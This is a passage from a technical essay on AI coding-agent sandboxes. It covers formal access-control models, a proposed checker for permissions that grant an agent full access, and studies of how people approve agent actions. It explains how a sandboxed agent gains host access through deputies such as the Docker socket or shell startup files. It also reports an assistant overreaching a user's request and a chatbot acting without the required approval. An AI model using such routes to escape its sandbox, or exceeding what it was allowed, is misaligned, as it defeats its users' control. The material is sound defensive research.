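In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither affects the main proof. They also pointed out that the definition of a leak is slightly odd, because it includes a program regaining a right that it had at the start and then lost. For a sandbox, the natural question is whether a particular program can ever get a particular right it didn't have at the start over a particular object. Tripunitara and Li proved that this question is undecidable too.

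These results don't rule out proving that a particular configuration is safe, or finding an algorithm for a restricted list of commands. Harrison and colleagues gave such an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they considered such systems too restricted to be realistic. They advised people who verify operating systems to study restricted or individual cases.

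### The take-grant model

The take-grant model restricts systems to four fixed rules instead of allowing any list of commands. According to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the model in 1976, and an algorithm can decide its security in linear time. Snyder (1980) explains in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that the model was a response to the undecidability proof.

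The model is a graph whose nodes are subjects, which can act, and objects, which can't. An arrow from *x* to *y* is labeled with the rights that *x* has over *y*. Two of the rights, *t* (take) and *g* (grant), are special.

- **Take:** If a subject *x* has *t* over *y*, and *y* has rights over *z*, then *x* can take any of those rights over *z* for itself.
- **Grant:** If a subject *x* has *g* over *y*, and *x* has rights over *z*, then *x* can give *y* any of those rights over *z*.
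- **Create:** A subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** A subject can give up any of its rights over something.

A short derivation, adapted from one of Snyder's, shows that a program can get rights from another program even when it seems able only to give them. Suppose a program A's only right over a helper program H is *g*, which lets A give rights to H, and H has the right to read a file F, written *r*.

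| Step | Rule | New arrow |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | A creates an object D | A → D (*t*, *g*) |
| 2 | A grants H the right *g* over D | H → D (*g*) |
| 3 | H grants D the right *r* over F | D → F (*r*) |
| 4 | A takes the right *r* over F from D | A → F (*r*) |

A can now read the file. The main question in this model is whether some sequence of the four rules, starting from a graph G, can give *x* a right *r* over *y*. Snyder calls this can·share(*r*, *x*, *y*, G). An algorithm can decide it in time proportional to the number of vertices plus the number of arrows in G, even though the rules let subjects create any number of new vertices.

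The algorithm is fast because it doesn't need to try sequences of rules. If every vertex is a subject, *x* can get *r* over *y* exactly when some vertex already has *r* over *y* and a chain of take or grant arrows connects *x* to that vertex. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter. Objects can't act, so rights can pass through them only in certain patterns. This complicates the condition, but the test still takes linear time.

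The derivation works only if H cooperates in step 3. Snyder therefore defines a second question, can·steal, which is whether *x* can get the right without any original holder granting it. In the example, the answer is no, because nobody has a take right over H. An algorithm can also decide this question in linear time. For an agent's sandbox, assuming cooperation is usually safer, since many deputies act on any request they receive.

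Take-grant still doesn't capture how a deputy such as the Docker daemon uses its root privileges on an agent's behalf without giving them to the agent. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* covers part of this gap with separate rules for information that moves without a transfer of rights. For example, if *x* can read from *y* and *y* can read from *z*, and both *x* and *y* are subjects, then information can reach *x* from *z*. Bishop assumes that information has flowed wherever it could, which is sensible for a security check. But the rules cover only reading and writing, and a deputy may also start programs or change settings.

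The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* concludes that the model, with extensions, can be used to find security flaws in existing computer systems.

### A practical checker

A checker for agent sandboxes can be simpler than either model. It needs a table of known deputies. Each row lists conditions and what the agent gains if all of them are true. A condition can be a permission in the policy or a fact about the machine. Most of the rows below follow from Anthropic's warnings about Claude Code.

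| Conditions | Deputy | What the agent gains |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Docker socket allowed; daemon runs as root | Docker daemon | Root access to the host |
| Apple events allowed, on macOS | macOS | Ability to run programs with the user's access |
| Shell startup files writable | The user's shell | Ability to run programs with the user's access |
| A tool that acts on a workspace file is exempt from the sandbox; workspace writable | The exempted tool | Ability to run programs with the user's access |
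| Direct connections to localhost allowed, on macOS | Any service listening there | Unknown until someone identifies the services |
| Root access to the host | None needed | Ability to run programs with the user's access |
| Ability to run programs with the user's access | None needed | The user's files and saved keys; every server the user can reach |

The checker then looks things up in the table repeatedly until it finds nothing new:

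1. Start a set A with every permission in the policy and every known fact about the machine.
2. Find all the rows whose conditions are all in A.
3. Add what those rows give to A, and record which row added each new item.
4. If step 3 added anything, go back to step 2.
5. Report every item in A that the sandbox is meant to deny, along with the rows that led to it.

The final set is called the closure of the policy. If each row has a set of conditions C and a set of gains G, then each pass computes

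Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ ⋃ { G : C ⊆ Aₙ }

and the checker stops when Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ. Every pass except the last adds at least one item, and the table contains a finite number of items, so the checker always stops.

Suppose a policy lets an agent write to its workspace, reach one package server and use the Docker socket, on a machine where the Docker daemon runs as root. The sandbox is meant to deny everything else.

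| Pass | What the checker adds |
| :- | :- |
| Start | Writable workspace, package server, Docker socket, daemon runs as root |
| 1 | Root access to the host |
| 2 | Ability to run programs with the user's access |
| 3 | The user's files and saved keys; every server the user can reach |
| 4 | Nothing, so the checker stops |

The report would show that the policy gives the agent everything the sandbox was protecting, and that the chain starts with the Docker socket. Without the socket, the closure would contain only the workspace, the package server and an irrelevant fact about Docker.

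The checker can find full-access permissions by computing the closure of the sandbox's default policy and then adding the user's exceptions one at a time. It has to include the defaults because some rows depend on them. For example, exempting a tool that acts on a workspace file is dangerous partly because the workspace is writable by default. The checker should also run on the whole policy, in case two exceptions are harmless separately but dangerous together.

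This method avoids the undecidability result because its rows can't create new subjects or objects and never remove anything from A. It needs both restrictions to be fast. Harrison and colleagues showed that a system without creation is decidable, but that the general problem for such systems probably takes exponential time. Bishop reports that Harrison and Ruzzo later proved that a system that can create things but never delete them is still undecidable. Because of the restrictions, the table has to be coarse. It treats running programs with the user's access as one item and doesn't predict what those programs will do.

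### What the checker misses

The closure is only as accurate as the table. If a policy allows a socket that no row mentions, the checker finds no consequences for it, even though the socket may be unsafe. The checker should therefore report unrecognized sockets and services as unknown, which will produce many unknowns on a Linux desktop's message bus.

A row also depends on an assumption about how its deputy behaves. The row for a filtering proxy must account for the proxy's check of host names, and the row is wrong if that check has a bug. Some deputies have complicated checks that depend on the user's account or the contents of the request, and a table can at best give a cautious approximation of these.

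Behavior changes between versions too. Since version 2.1.257, for example, a project's own settings can no longer turn on Claude Code's mode that bypasses permission prompts. A checker that doesn't account for the version could miss a real problem or warn about a line that has no effect. Rows therefore need version numbers, and someone has to update the rows as the software changes.

Even finding out which permissions are in force takes some work. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code combines lists of paths from several settings files, but ignores some settings unless they come from the user or an administrator. Permission rules also affect the sandbox. A rule that lets the agent's web-fetching tool read from a domain also opens that domain to sandboxed commands, and approving a domain permanently at a prompt saves such a rule. But a rule with a wildcard at the end of the domain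 name applies only to the web-fetching tool. A checker therefore has to read the permission rules as well as the sandbox settings, and treat rules with these wildcards differently.

Finally, some of the conditions are facts about the machine, such as whether the Docker daemon runs as root. A scanner that reads only a code repository can't check them, but a checker that runs on the developer's computer can.

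Little research has examined mistakes of this kind. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and that none addresses errors in writing the policy.

### What surveys of real configurations found

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,171 public GitHub repositories containing files that configure coding agents. They classified 2,660 as setups, which have at least two kinds of component, such as hooks, skills (reusable instructions, sometimes with scripts) and MCP server declarations. The other 511 were collections of skills.

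The study found broad execution grants in 67 setups (2.5%). These are permission rules that approve any shell command, or nearly any use of a program that can run other code, such as Python. Only 533 setups had hooks or settings, and 12.6% of those had such a grant. Skills can also contain broad grants, because a skill can approve tools in advance for the turn in which the agent uses it. Counting both kinds, 165 setups (6.2%) had a broad grant.

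In a larger number of setups, 260, a declaration for an MCP server named a software package without fixing the package's version, so the same configuration could start different code after an update. This matters because local MCP servers usually run outside the sandbox.

#### An error that two programs shared

The original scan counted wildcard rules for the file-searching program `find` as broad grants, because `find` can also run other programs and delete files. But according to Claude Code's documentation, a wildcard rule for `find` doesn't automatically approve those two uses. When Kapner and colleagues corrected this, they removed 62 findings, 36 in settings files and 26 in skills. Sixteen setups dropped out of the settings category, almost a fifth of its original total.

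The team had written a second program to audit the first. It downloaded the flagged repositories again and repeated the checks with separate code. The audit didn't catch the error because the team had written both programs with the same mistaken assumption about what the rule allowed. In the corrected data, the two programs' results match for all 125 remaining broad grants in settings files, but this confirms only that the rules exist in the files, not that Claude Code treats them as the researchers expect.

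The same could happen with any warning about permissions. A checker can read a file correctly and still be wrong about what a line means, and a second checker built from the same table will repeat the mistake. Kapner and colleagues recommend test cases for each version of an agent, covering both broad grants and documented exceptions. Running these tests against the agent itself would be better, since documentation can be wrong or out of date. Kapner and colleagues haven't exhaustively tested the other rules in their study, so there may be more errors of this kind.

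False warnings are also a problem, because people who see too many may stop reading them. An experimental part of the scanner followed connections between components to look for ways passwords or keys could leak to the network. It flagged six repositories, and none had the suspected leak. In five, a key was going to the service that had issued it. A checker based on closure could easily make similar mistakes if its rows recorded only which programs can contact each other.

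#### Declarations and effects

The 2.5% figure describes what people have written in public files, not what agents can do on real machines. Kapner and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone used the configurations, whether a sandbox was on, or whether other rules overrode the grants. They also didn't measure how many broad grants the scanner missed. The scanner doesn't check some build tools that can run code, for example.

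Broad grants also differ slightly from full-access permissions. If the sandbox is on, a command that a broad grant approves still runs inside it, although in Claude Code the grant also approves retrying the command outside the sandbox.

Public repositories are probably a poor place to look for exceptions to a sandbox. When a user changes the sandbox through Claude Code's panel, Claude Code saves the choice in a local settings file and sets Git to ignore that file. Some of the riskiest settings, including the one for Apple events, have no effect in a project's files, so users have to put them in their personal settings, which a survey of repositories will rarely include. The true rate of full-access permissions among users could therefore be much higher or lower than 2.5%.

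Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 10,008 public repositories in June 2026. Only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%) declared explicit permissions, compared with 33.4% of workflow files for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build system. Madatha calls the first figure indicative because the permission extractor was fragile. The comparison is also a little unfair, since many of the agent files are plain-language instructions, where nobody would expect permissions. An agent whose file declares no permissions may still have some, because the product's defaults and the user's settings still apply.

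Madatha's data on how people maintain these files may be more useful. About 58% of the agent files had only one commit, meaning nobody had revised them. Most were only a few months old, which partly explains this. But what a permission allows can change even if the file doesn't, so old configurations are worth checking again after an update.

People also copy configurations. About 10% of the files in the study were exact duplicates of files in other repositories, after an adjustment for forks (copies of a whole repository). Four fifths of the files were GitHub Actions workflows, so this doesn't show how often people copy agent settings. People who copy agent settings may copy an exception that was reasonable only in its original container.

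### The Kubernetes list

Kubernetes, the container system, offers a precedent for the table of deputies. Administrators give users and programs rights over particular kinds of object. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists eleven areas where such a right can lead to more access than the administrator intended, and explains why. Some of them closely resemble the cases in agent sandboxes:

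| Right | What it also allows |
| :- | :- |
| List Secrets (stored passwords and keys) | Reading their contents |
| Create workloads in a namespace (a section of the cluster) | Using the Secrets there, and the access of any service account there |
| Create persistent volumes (storage for containers) | Access to the file system of the machine that runs the containers |
| "Get" on nodes/proxy | Running commands in every pod (group of containers) on that machine |
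| Change a namespace's labels | Possibly loosening its security policy |

The right to create workloads in Kubernetes is much like access to the Docker socket. Someone with that right can have Kubernetes start a container, which can use things that the person has no direct right to read.

The scanner's mistake about `find` was to treat a rule as broader than it was. In the fourth row, the name makes a right look narrower than it is, and a good table has to correct both kinds of mistake. "Get" normally means reading, so an administrator might give it to a monitoring tool without much thought. A revision in January 2026 strengthened the list's warning about nodes/proxy, which now states that "get" there "is not a read-only permission".

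The Kubernetes documentation also warns against wildcards, because they cover future object types as well as existing ones. Adding an extension to the cluster can therefore give someone more access without any change to their rights. A setting that opens every Unix socket has the same problem whenever the user installs a new service.

Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, a guide to Google's Kubernetes service, refers people who design roles to the Kubernetes list instead of repeating it. A shared list for coding agents could be just as useful, since their makers have to deal with many of the same deputies, including Docker, D-Bus and the user's shell. It would have to be more complicated, though, because the service behind a socket or a port can differ from laptop to laptop, while Kubernetes objects work in much the same way in every cluster.

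### What agents' own checkers report

Claude Code has a diagnostic command, `claude doctor`, that checks an installation for problems. Anthropic's sandbox documentation describes four of its warnings:

- **TLS termination is unavailable.** Claude Code can hide a key from sandboxed commands by showing them a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in requests to approved servers. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. If it can't, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails.
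- **A destination for a hidden key can never match.** The user has written an address in a form that the proxy will never recognize, so the proxy won't insert the key.
- **A network address has an unreliable spelling.** Some IPv6 addresses are ambiguous without brackets. In a list of blocked addresses, Claude Code blocks every possible reading. In a list of allowed ones, it never allows more than the user wrote.
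- **A killed session left placeholder files behind.** These can stop Claude Code from saving settings.

All four checks cover settings that don't work as the user intended, usually with the result that something fails or stays blocked. None covers a setting that works but gives the agent too much access, so a user who allowed the Docker socket and then ran `claude doctor` would get no warning about it from them.

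The `/sandbox` command opens a panel that shows the sandbox settings Claude Code has combined from all their sources, along with most of the protected paths for that machine. Users can see which permissions are in force, but they still have to know what each one allows in practice.

A command like `claude doctor` would be a natural place for a closure check. It runs on the user's machine, so it could check whether the Docker daemon runs as root, which services are listening on localhost and which version of the agent is installed. The agent's makers also know best how it interprets its rules, which should make mistakes like the one about `find` less likely. Kapner and colleagues similarly recommend that agent developers show users the effective scope of each grant, taking into account the sandbox and any rules that override it. Repository scanners could still catch broad rules before people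 copy them, but they can't replace a check on the machine where the agent runs.

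## Warning the people who configure agents

A checker's report helps only if someone acts on it. People often change a sandbox's settings in the middle of another task, when a command fails and the fix they find is to loosen the sandbox.

### When the fix is a wider sandbox

At that point, a developer might find a page like Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*. Magpie is a framework that software projects can adopt for working with coding agents. Its setup for Claude Code is stricter than the default and makes most of the home directory unreadable, so ordinary tools fail more often. The page covers sixteen problems. Most entries give the error message, its cause, a fix and some notes. The notes often set a limit on how much to allow.

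The error messages rarely mention the sandbox. For example, if the sandbox stops Git from contacting the SSH agent, Git may report that a private key is missing. A developer who has spent an hour checking their keys will be relieved to find a setting that solves the problem, and may not read the notes below it.

| Problem | Magpie's fix | What the entry explains about the cost |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Git can't read the public key it signs with | Allow reading that one file | A public key isn't secret, but its directory also holds private keys |
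| SSH agent unreachable on a Mac | Open its socket | Don't open the whole temporary directory; nothing about other commands using the keys |
| SSH agent unreachable on Linux | Run the command outside the sandbox, or open every Unix socket | The setting opens more than the SSH agent's socket, so it needs extra read restrictions |
| A test can't start a local server | Turn on allowLocalBinding and, if necessary, allow localhost | No new destinations outside the computer; nothing about other local services |
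| Docker can't connect | Use a gateway that checks each request | Direct access to Docker would give the agent unrestricted access to the host |
| GitHub's tool fails on a Mac | Exempt it from the sandbox | One shortcut needs a check to stop it overwriting the user's files; little about the tool's other access |
| The package tool uv can't install Python | Install it from an ordinary terminal | Programs outside the sandbox run these files, so commands inside must not change them |

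Magpie tells contributors to find the smallest change that fixes each problem, and several entries explain what a broader change would expose. The entry on local servers is less reliable. It says allowing localhost is harmless because no traffic leaves the computer, but it leaves out what local programs could do on request. On a Mac, as Anthropic warns, allowLocalBinding also lets commands use other local services to act outside the sandbox.

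The entry for GitHub's tool has a similar gap. Magpie writes that "there is nothing to widen", because its standard settings already exempt the tool. Someone who copies the fix into different settings will take all the tool's commands out of the sandbox.

Even people who think hard about sandboxes can miss an indirect effect. An earlier version of Magpie's script for adjusting Claude Code's settings reduced approval prompts by adding one of Magpie's own directories to the list of working directories. Sandboxed commands can write to any working directory, and some commands that run from this one are exempt from the sandbox, so code inside the sandbox could have changed programs that run outside it. The script also once made uv's directory writable, which had much the same effect. Magpie has since corrected both mistakes, and its settings checker, sandbox-lint, now rejects them.

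### Approval fatigue

Most of the evidence on how people respond to warnings concerns the prompts that agents show before running a command. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. A high approval rate is not bad in itself, since most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic had a research company test how people respond to unsafe commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During coding tasks, one prompt showed each tester a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

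Anthropic was promoting auto mode, and the testers weren't working on their own computers, so they risked little by approving. The decline over a session is probably more informative than the overall rate, although boredom with a paid task could explain part of it.

Users also change their settings to avoid prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. It isn't entirely clear whether these percentages are of all users or only of those with rules, but either way they are far above the 2.5% of public setups in which Kapner and colleagues found broad grants. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

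*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, raises the concern that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". If so, adding a prompt for each risky sandbox setting could make the problem worse.

### Rules that people write in advance

People could instead decide once, before the agent starts, when they have time to think. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested.

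One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first wrote four rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Group | Overreach actions blocked |
| :- | :- |
| Approved each action | 60% |
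| Model reviewed actions first | 54% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the model-reviewed group was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise. Although it looks cautious, it postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to approve.

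The rules about private information show this most clearly. Every action they covered in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking anything useful. Participants could not have known this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

In the model-reviewed group, the model correctly referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. People may likewise go ahead after a checker warns them, even if the warning is accurate.

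These approvals weren't necessarily mistakes. Some of the overreach was mild, such as adding $12 travel insurance or calling the airport to confirm a flight, and participants may have been happy to accept it. The approvals also had no real consequences. Yan added some participants to the group with rules later, without random assignment, though the result was similar in the original sample. The study suggests only that letting people write their own rules doesn't protect them if the rules don't settle the hard cases. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so how safe people feel is a poor measure of how well a permission system works.

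### What people look at

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied people closer to those who configure sandboxes. They interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

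Respondents relied heavily on the type of access when deciding what to grant. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 56.1% would never grant root access. These habits are sensible when a request's wording makes its effect clear. But the setting that opens the Docker socket isn't labeled as root access, so someone who would never grant root access might open the socket, which usually has the same effect.

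The survey also found that 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment. This makes sense if the environment really is isolated, but someone who has undone their sandbox with a single exception may keep granting permissions because they believe the sandbox still protects them.

Research on phones found similar problems much earlier. Yan cites a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues as evidence that Android users may overlook or misunderstand permissions. Salerno and colleagues cite later Android research in which people's views on access to data depended on the context. Android permissions tended to name what an app could reach, such as the user's contacts, while a sandbox setting may name only a channel to another program, which is probably harder to understand.

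In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not study their users. None of the 21 systems fully met all three of their criteria: requiring little effort from users, stating policies in a formally precise way, and enforcing them without relying on an AI model's judgment. The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or automatic review that users could barely see or control.

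#### What nobody has tested

None of these studies tested whether people understand transitive privilege. Yan's participants judged direct actions, such as a purchase. Anthropic's testers saw obviously dangerous commands, and Salerno and colleagues asked about broad types of access.

The idea that people underestimate these permissions is only a reasonable guess until someone tests it directly. Magpie's two mistakes support the guess, since the people who made them were trying to build a stricter sandbox. In a fairly simple test, researchers could show one group of developers a setting, such as one that opens the Docker socket, and ask which of several things a sandboxed command could then do. They could show a second group the same setting with a sentence about its consequences, and compare how many people in each group turn it on.

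### What each kind of warning can do

The easiest way to warn people about a setting is through its name, which everyone who types it will see. The flag that makes Claude Code skip its permission prompts begins with "dangerously", as does the parameter for running a command outside the sandbox. Yet a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. The name clearly doesn't deter everyone, but the figure doesn't prove that it has no effect. Some of these sessions may run in containers where bypassing prompts is reasonable, and people who have made it their default never see the flag again.

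A setting's name can show that it is risky but is too short to explain why. If every risky setting had "dangerously" in its name, people would probably stop noticing the word. It seems best to reserve the word for full-access permissions, some of which have neutral names today, such as allowAppleEvents. A warning in the name doesn't work for a general list of allowed sockets, because the danger depends on which socket the user adds.

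The names of permission settings also have to be accurate. Michael and Roesner found that when they set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", the chatbot sometimes acted without asking, for example by creating an email draft. The only stricter setting blocked the tool entirely.

Documentation has room to explain conditions and alternatives, but it only helps people who read it, and where a warning appears matters a lot. In Anthropic's sandbox documentation from November 2025, the warning about the Docker socket was under "Security Limitations", well after the configuration section. The current version's troubleshooting section puts some of the warnings next to the fixes. The entry on Apple events explains the risk right after it names the setting. The entry on Docker recommends exempting particular commands and links to another section for what those commands can reach.

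A warning shown when a user grants a permission should reach more people than documentation does. But users add many sandbox exceptions by editing a settings file in a text editor, where no dialog appears. Claude Code does show a prompt when a command needs access to a new domain or would run outside the sandbox. The prompt for running outside the sandbox is titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)", which is accurate but leaves the user to work out what the command could do.

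A better message would state the consequence. For the Docker socket, it might read: "Any command in the sandbox will be able to use Docker to read and change every file on this computer." A closure check like the one in the previous section could supply this text, because it records what each permission leads to. Yan similarly suggests showing people examples of the actions a rule would cover before they choose it.

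Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone. This would also be useful for sandbox settings, because removing a setting is easy but doesn't undo what the agent did while it was in place. For example, deleting the line that opens a socket closes the socket, but it doesn't bring back a key that a command has already copied.

Magpie has a tool that comes close to showing developers a message at the moment they make a choice. After each shell command, it looks for known error messages and prints a line pointing to the matching entry in the catalogue. This should save developers a lot of time, but it also makes every fix easier to find, including those whose drawbacks the catalogue leaves out, so the quality of the entries matters even more.

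#### Labels and review in app stores

Linux app stores warn people before they install an application. GNOME's software installer and Flathub, the main store for Flatpak applications, summarize an application's permissions and label some applications as potentially unsafe. Snap, Canonical's rival format, has "classic" applications that run without a sandbox, and users must explicitly accept this when they install one from the command line.

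A label is useful because people see it while they can still choose a different application, but it reduces many permissions to a few words. A text editor that can open any file may get the same label as an application that can start any program on the host, and people who see that label on many ordinary applications will learn to ignore it. Labeling also requires someone to know which permissions are dangerous, and no complete list of them exists for the Linux message bus.

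Agents could show similar labels for the MCP servers and plugins that people install. Labels wouldn't help with exceptions that users write themselves, since those don't come from a store.

Review lets someone other than the requester decide. The Snap Store requires approval before it will publish a classic application, and Flathub holds back updates that change an application's permissions until a person has checked them. Apple's reviewers stopped the app that requested permission to control Terminal. A reviewer sees many similar requests and isn't in the middle of the task that the permission would unblock. But review is slow, and a developer working alone has nobody to do it. In a company, the security team could review requests for the few permissions that give full access and leave the rest to developers.

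### Protections that don't rely on attention

Claude Code restricts which settings files can turn on certain options. It can read settings from the project's repository, the user's home directory, the command line and the organization. The repository's files come with the code, often from people the user doesn't know. If those files could change any setting, downloading a project could weaken the sandbox, and a warning about the choice wouldn't help because the user wouldn't have chosen anything.

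Claude Code therefore ignores several settings when they come from a repository, including those that allow Apple events, turn off file isolation, or let the proxy insert the user's real credentials into requests.

This protection is incomplete because, by default, a repository's files can still exempt commands from the sandbox, add writable directories and open sockets. Claude Code presumably accepts these settings because projects often need them, but they include some of the exceptions most likely to give full access, so it is worth reading a project's agent settings before running an agent in it.

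The restriction also means that a setting Claude Code won't accept from a project has to go in the user's own file, where it applies to every project. Magpie recommends putting exceptions that only one workflow needs in the project's file, because they affect fewer projects there and are easier for an auditor to find. One way around this is to pass the setting when starting a session, so a developer who needs Apple events for an afternoon can allow them for that session only.

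In auto mode, Claude Code also ignores any rules the user has set that approve every shell command or every use of an interpreter, because commands covered by those rules would otherwise skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic doesn't describe anything similar for sandbox exceptions, so a socket that the user has opened presumably stays open. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that any list of overly broad rules will be incomplete.

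#### Administrator locks

An organization can go further with managed settings, which override individual developers' settings. If the managed settings forbid retrying commands outside the sandbox, Claude Code treats the sandbox as required by the administrator and, since version 2.1.285, ignores anything in a repository's files that would loosen it, including exempted commands and open sockets.

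Developers' own settings are harder to control. The administrator's value is final for a setting that is either on or off, but Claude Code normally combines the administrator's lists with the developer's, so the developer can add entries. Administrators can lock the lists of allowed domains and readable paths, but not the lists of exempted commands or writable directories. So even when a company requires the sandbox, a developer can still exempt Docker from it. To prevent this, the company has to run the whole agent inside a stronger boundary, such as a virtual machine.

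Locking the sandbox can also make exceptions broader. When a user permanently approves a domain, Claude Code normally saves the choice for the current project. If the administrator requires the sandbox, it saves the choice in the user's own settings instead. This keeps repository files from loosening the sandbox, but an approval meant for one project then applies to all of them.

#### Offering a safer fix

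The most promising approach is probably to offer a fix that solves the developer's problem without the dangerous permission. Some of these fixes are simple. For example, when a sandboxed command can't reach the clipboard, Anthropic suggests using Claude Code's own copy command, which needs no exception to the sandbox.

Securing Docker takes more work. Magpie runs a gateway outside the sandbox that holds the only connection to the Docker daemon and checks every request before passing it on. If a request would give a container access to a directory outside the permitted ones, the gateway refuses it with a message that names the directory and the rule. Magpie's sandbox-lint also rejects settings that allow direct access to the usual Docker sockets, but it doesn't check Docker commands that a user exempts from the sandbox.

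The gateway can't inspect the data stream that Docker's newer build system uses, so it refuses those builds. Tools that need Docker's socket inside a container also fail. Both problems affect Breeze, the development environment for Apache Airflow. Magpie instructs agents in this situation to stop and report the refusal, so the user can decide whether to run the tool from their own terminal.

On Linux, the gateway also requires a broad permission, because Claude Code can't allow individual sockets there. Users have to open all of them and then add read restrictions to hide the dangerous ones. This is less secure than the Mac version because it depends on someone having listed every dangerous socket.

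Anthropic suggests fixing the same error by exempting the Docker commands the user needs, which Magpie considers unacceptable. Anthropic's fix takes one line in a settings file, while Magpie's requires installing and running another program. Most developers will probably choose Anthropic's fix unless the agent's maker builds in something like Magpie's, as Docker's own agent sandboxes do with their private engines.

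### Will people turn the sandbox off?

Locks and warnings could backfire if people respond by abandoning the sandbox. In the March post, Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuration. Bypassing permissions offers no protection but needs no maintenance, so a developer frustrated with the sandbox may well choose it. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue with permission prompts was pushing its engineers toward skipping the checks entirely.

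A sandbox failure can also disable other protections. Magpie describes a setup in which the sandbox hid a shared directory of Git hooks. Git silently skips missing hooks, so the agent's commits succeeded without the usual checks, and nobody saw an error until the project's automated tests failed. People who have experienced this have good reason to distrust strict settings.

This is a strong argument against frequent warnings but a weaker one against locks. A warning takes some of the user's attention every time it appears, whereas someone who never needs Apple events won't notice that a repository can't turn them on. Locks cause trouble mainly when they block something people need, and the usual answer then is to provide a safer way to do it.

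Warnings are also more likely to work if they are rare. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may reject plans because they want different code, not because they see a danger, but the difference suggests that people pay attention when a decision seems important. Full-access permissions come up much less often than ordinary commands, so an agent that runs sandboxed commands without prompts could interrupt users only for the few settings that would undo the sandbox.

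An administrator can lock the sandbox on, but developers can still run a blocked command in another terminal or switch to a different agent. Running one command by hand is often a good outcome, because the developer has chosen that command and the agent gains no lasting access. Switching to an agent with no sandbox is much worse, so an organization that locks its settings should also give developers a quick way to request an exception.

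Some people will turn the sandbox off whatever the designers do. They at least know it is off, and can take more care or move the agent to a virtual machine. Granting a full-access permission instead leaves more protection against simple accidents, but the user may believe the sandbox is still fully intact.

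## What capability-based security offers

Even with warnings and locks, a deputy uses its own access to carry out requests from inside the sandbox. In capability-based security, which dates from the 1960s, the requester instead supplies the access along with the request.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

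Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics for the programming language to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer then named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that directory.

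The customer supplied only a file name, and the compiler's own license gave it the right to write to that file. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its license and the customer, and no way to specify which one to use. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program led to use its own access for a requester who was not meant to have that access.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file in its own directory, but some people might have a good reason to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but someone would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. The code was correct when Tymshare wrote it and became wrong only when the company added the license. Tymshare eventually gave programs a way to specify which of two authorities they were using, but some applications soon needed more than two, and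 the fix didn't extend easily to things other than files.

The Docker daemon is in a similar position when an agent requests a host directory and the daemon uses its root access to open it. But unlike Tymshare, which never meant customers to write to the billing file, Docker designed its daemon to share any directory a requester names, so the mistake lies with whoever gave the agent the socket.

### Naming and access in one reference

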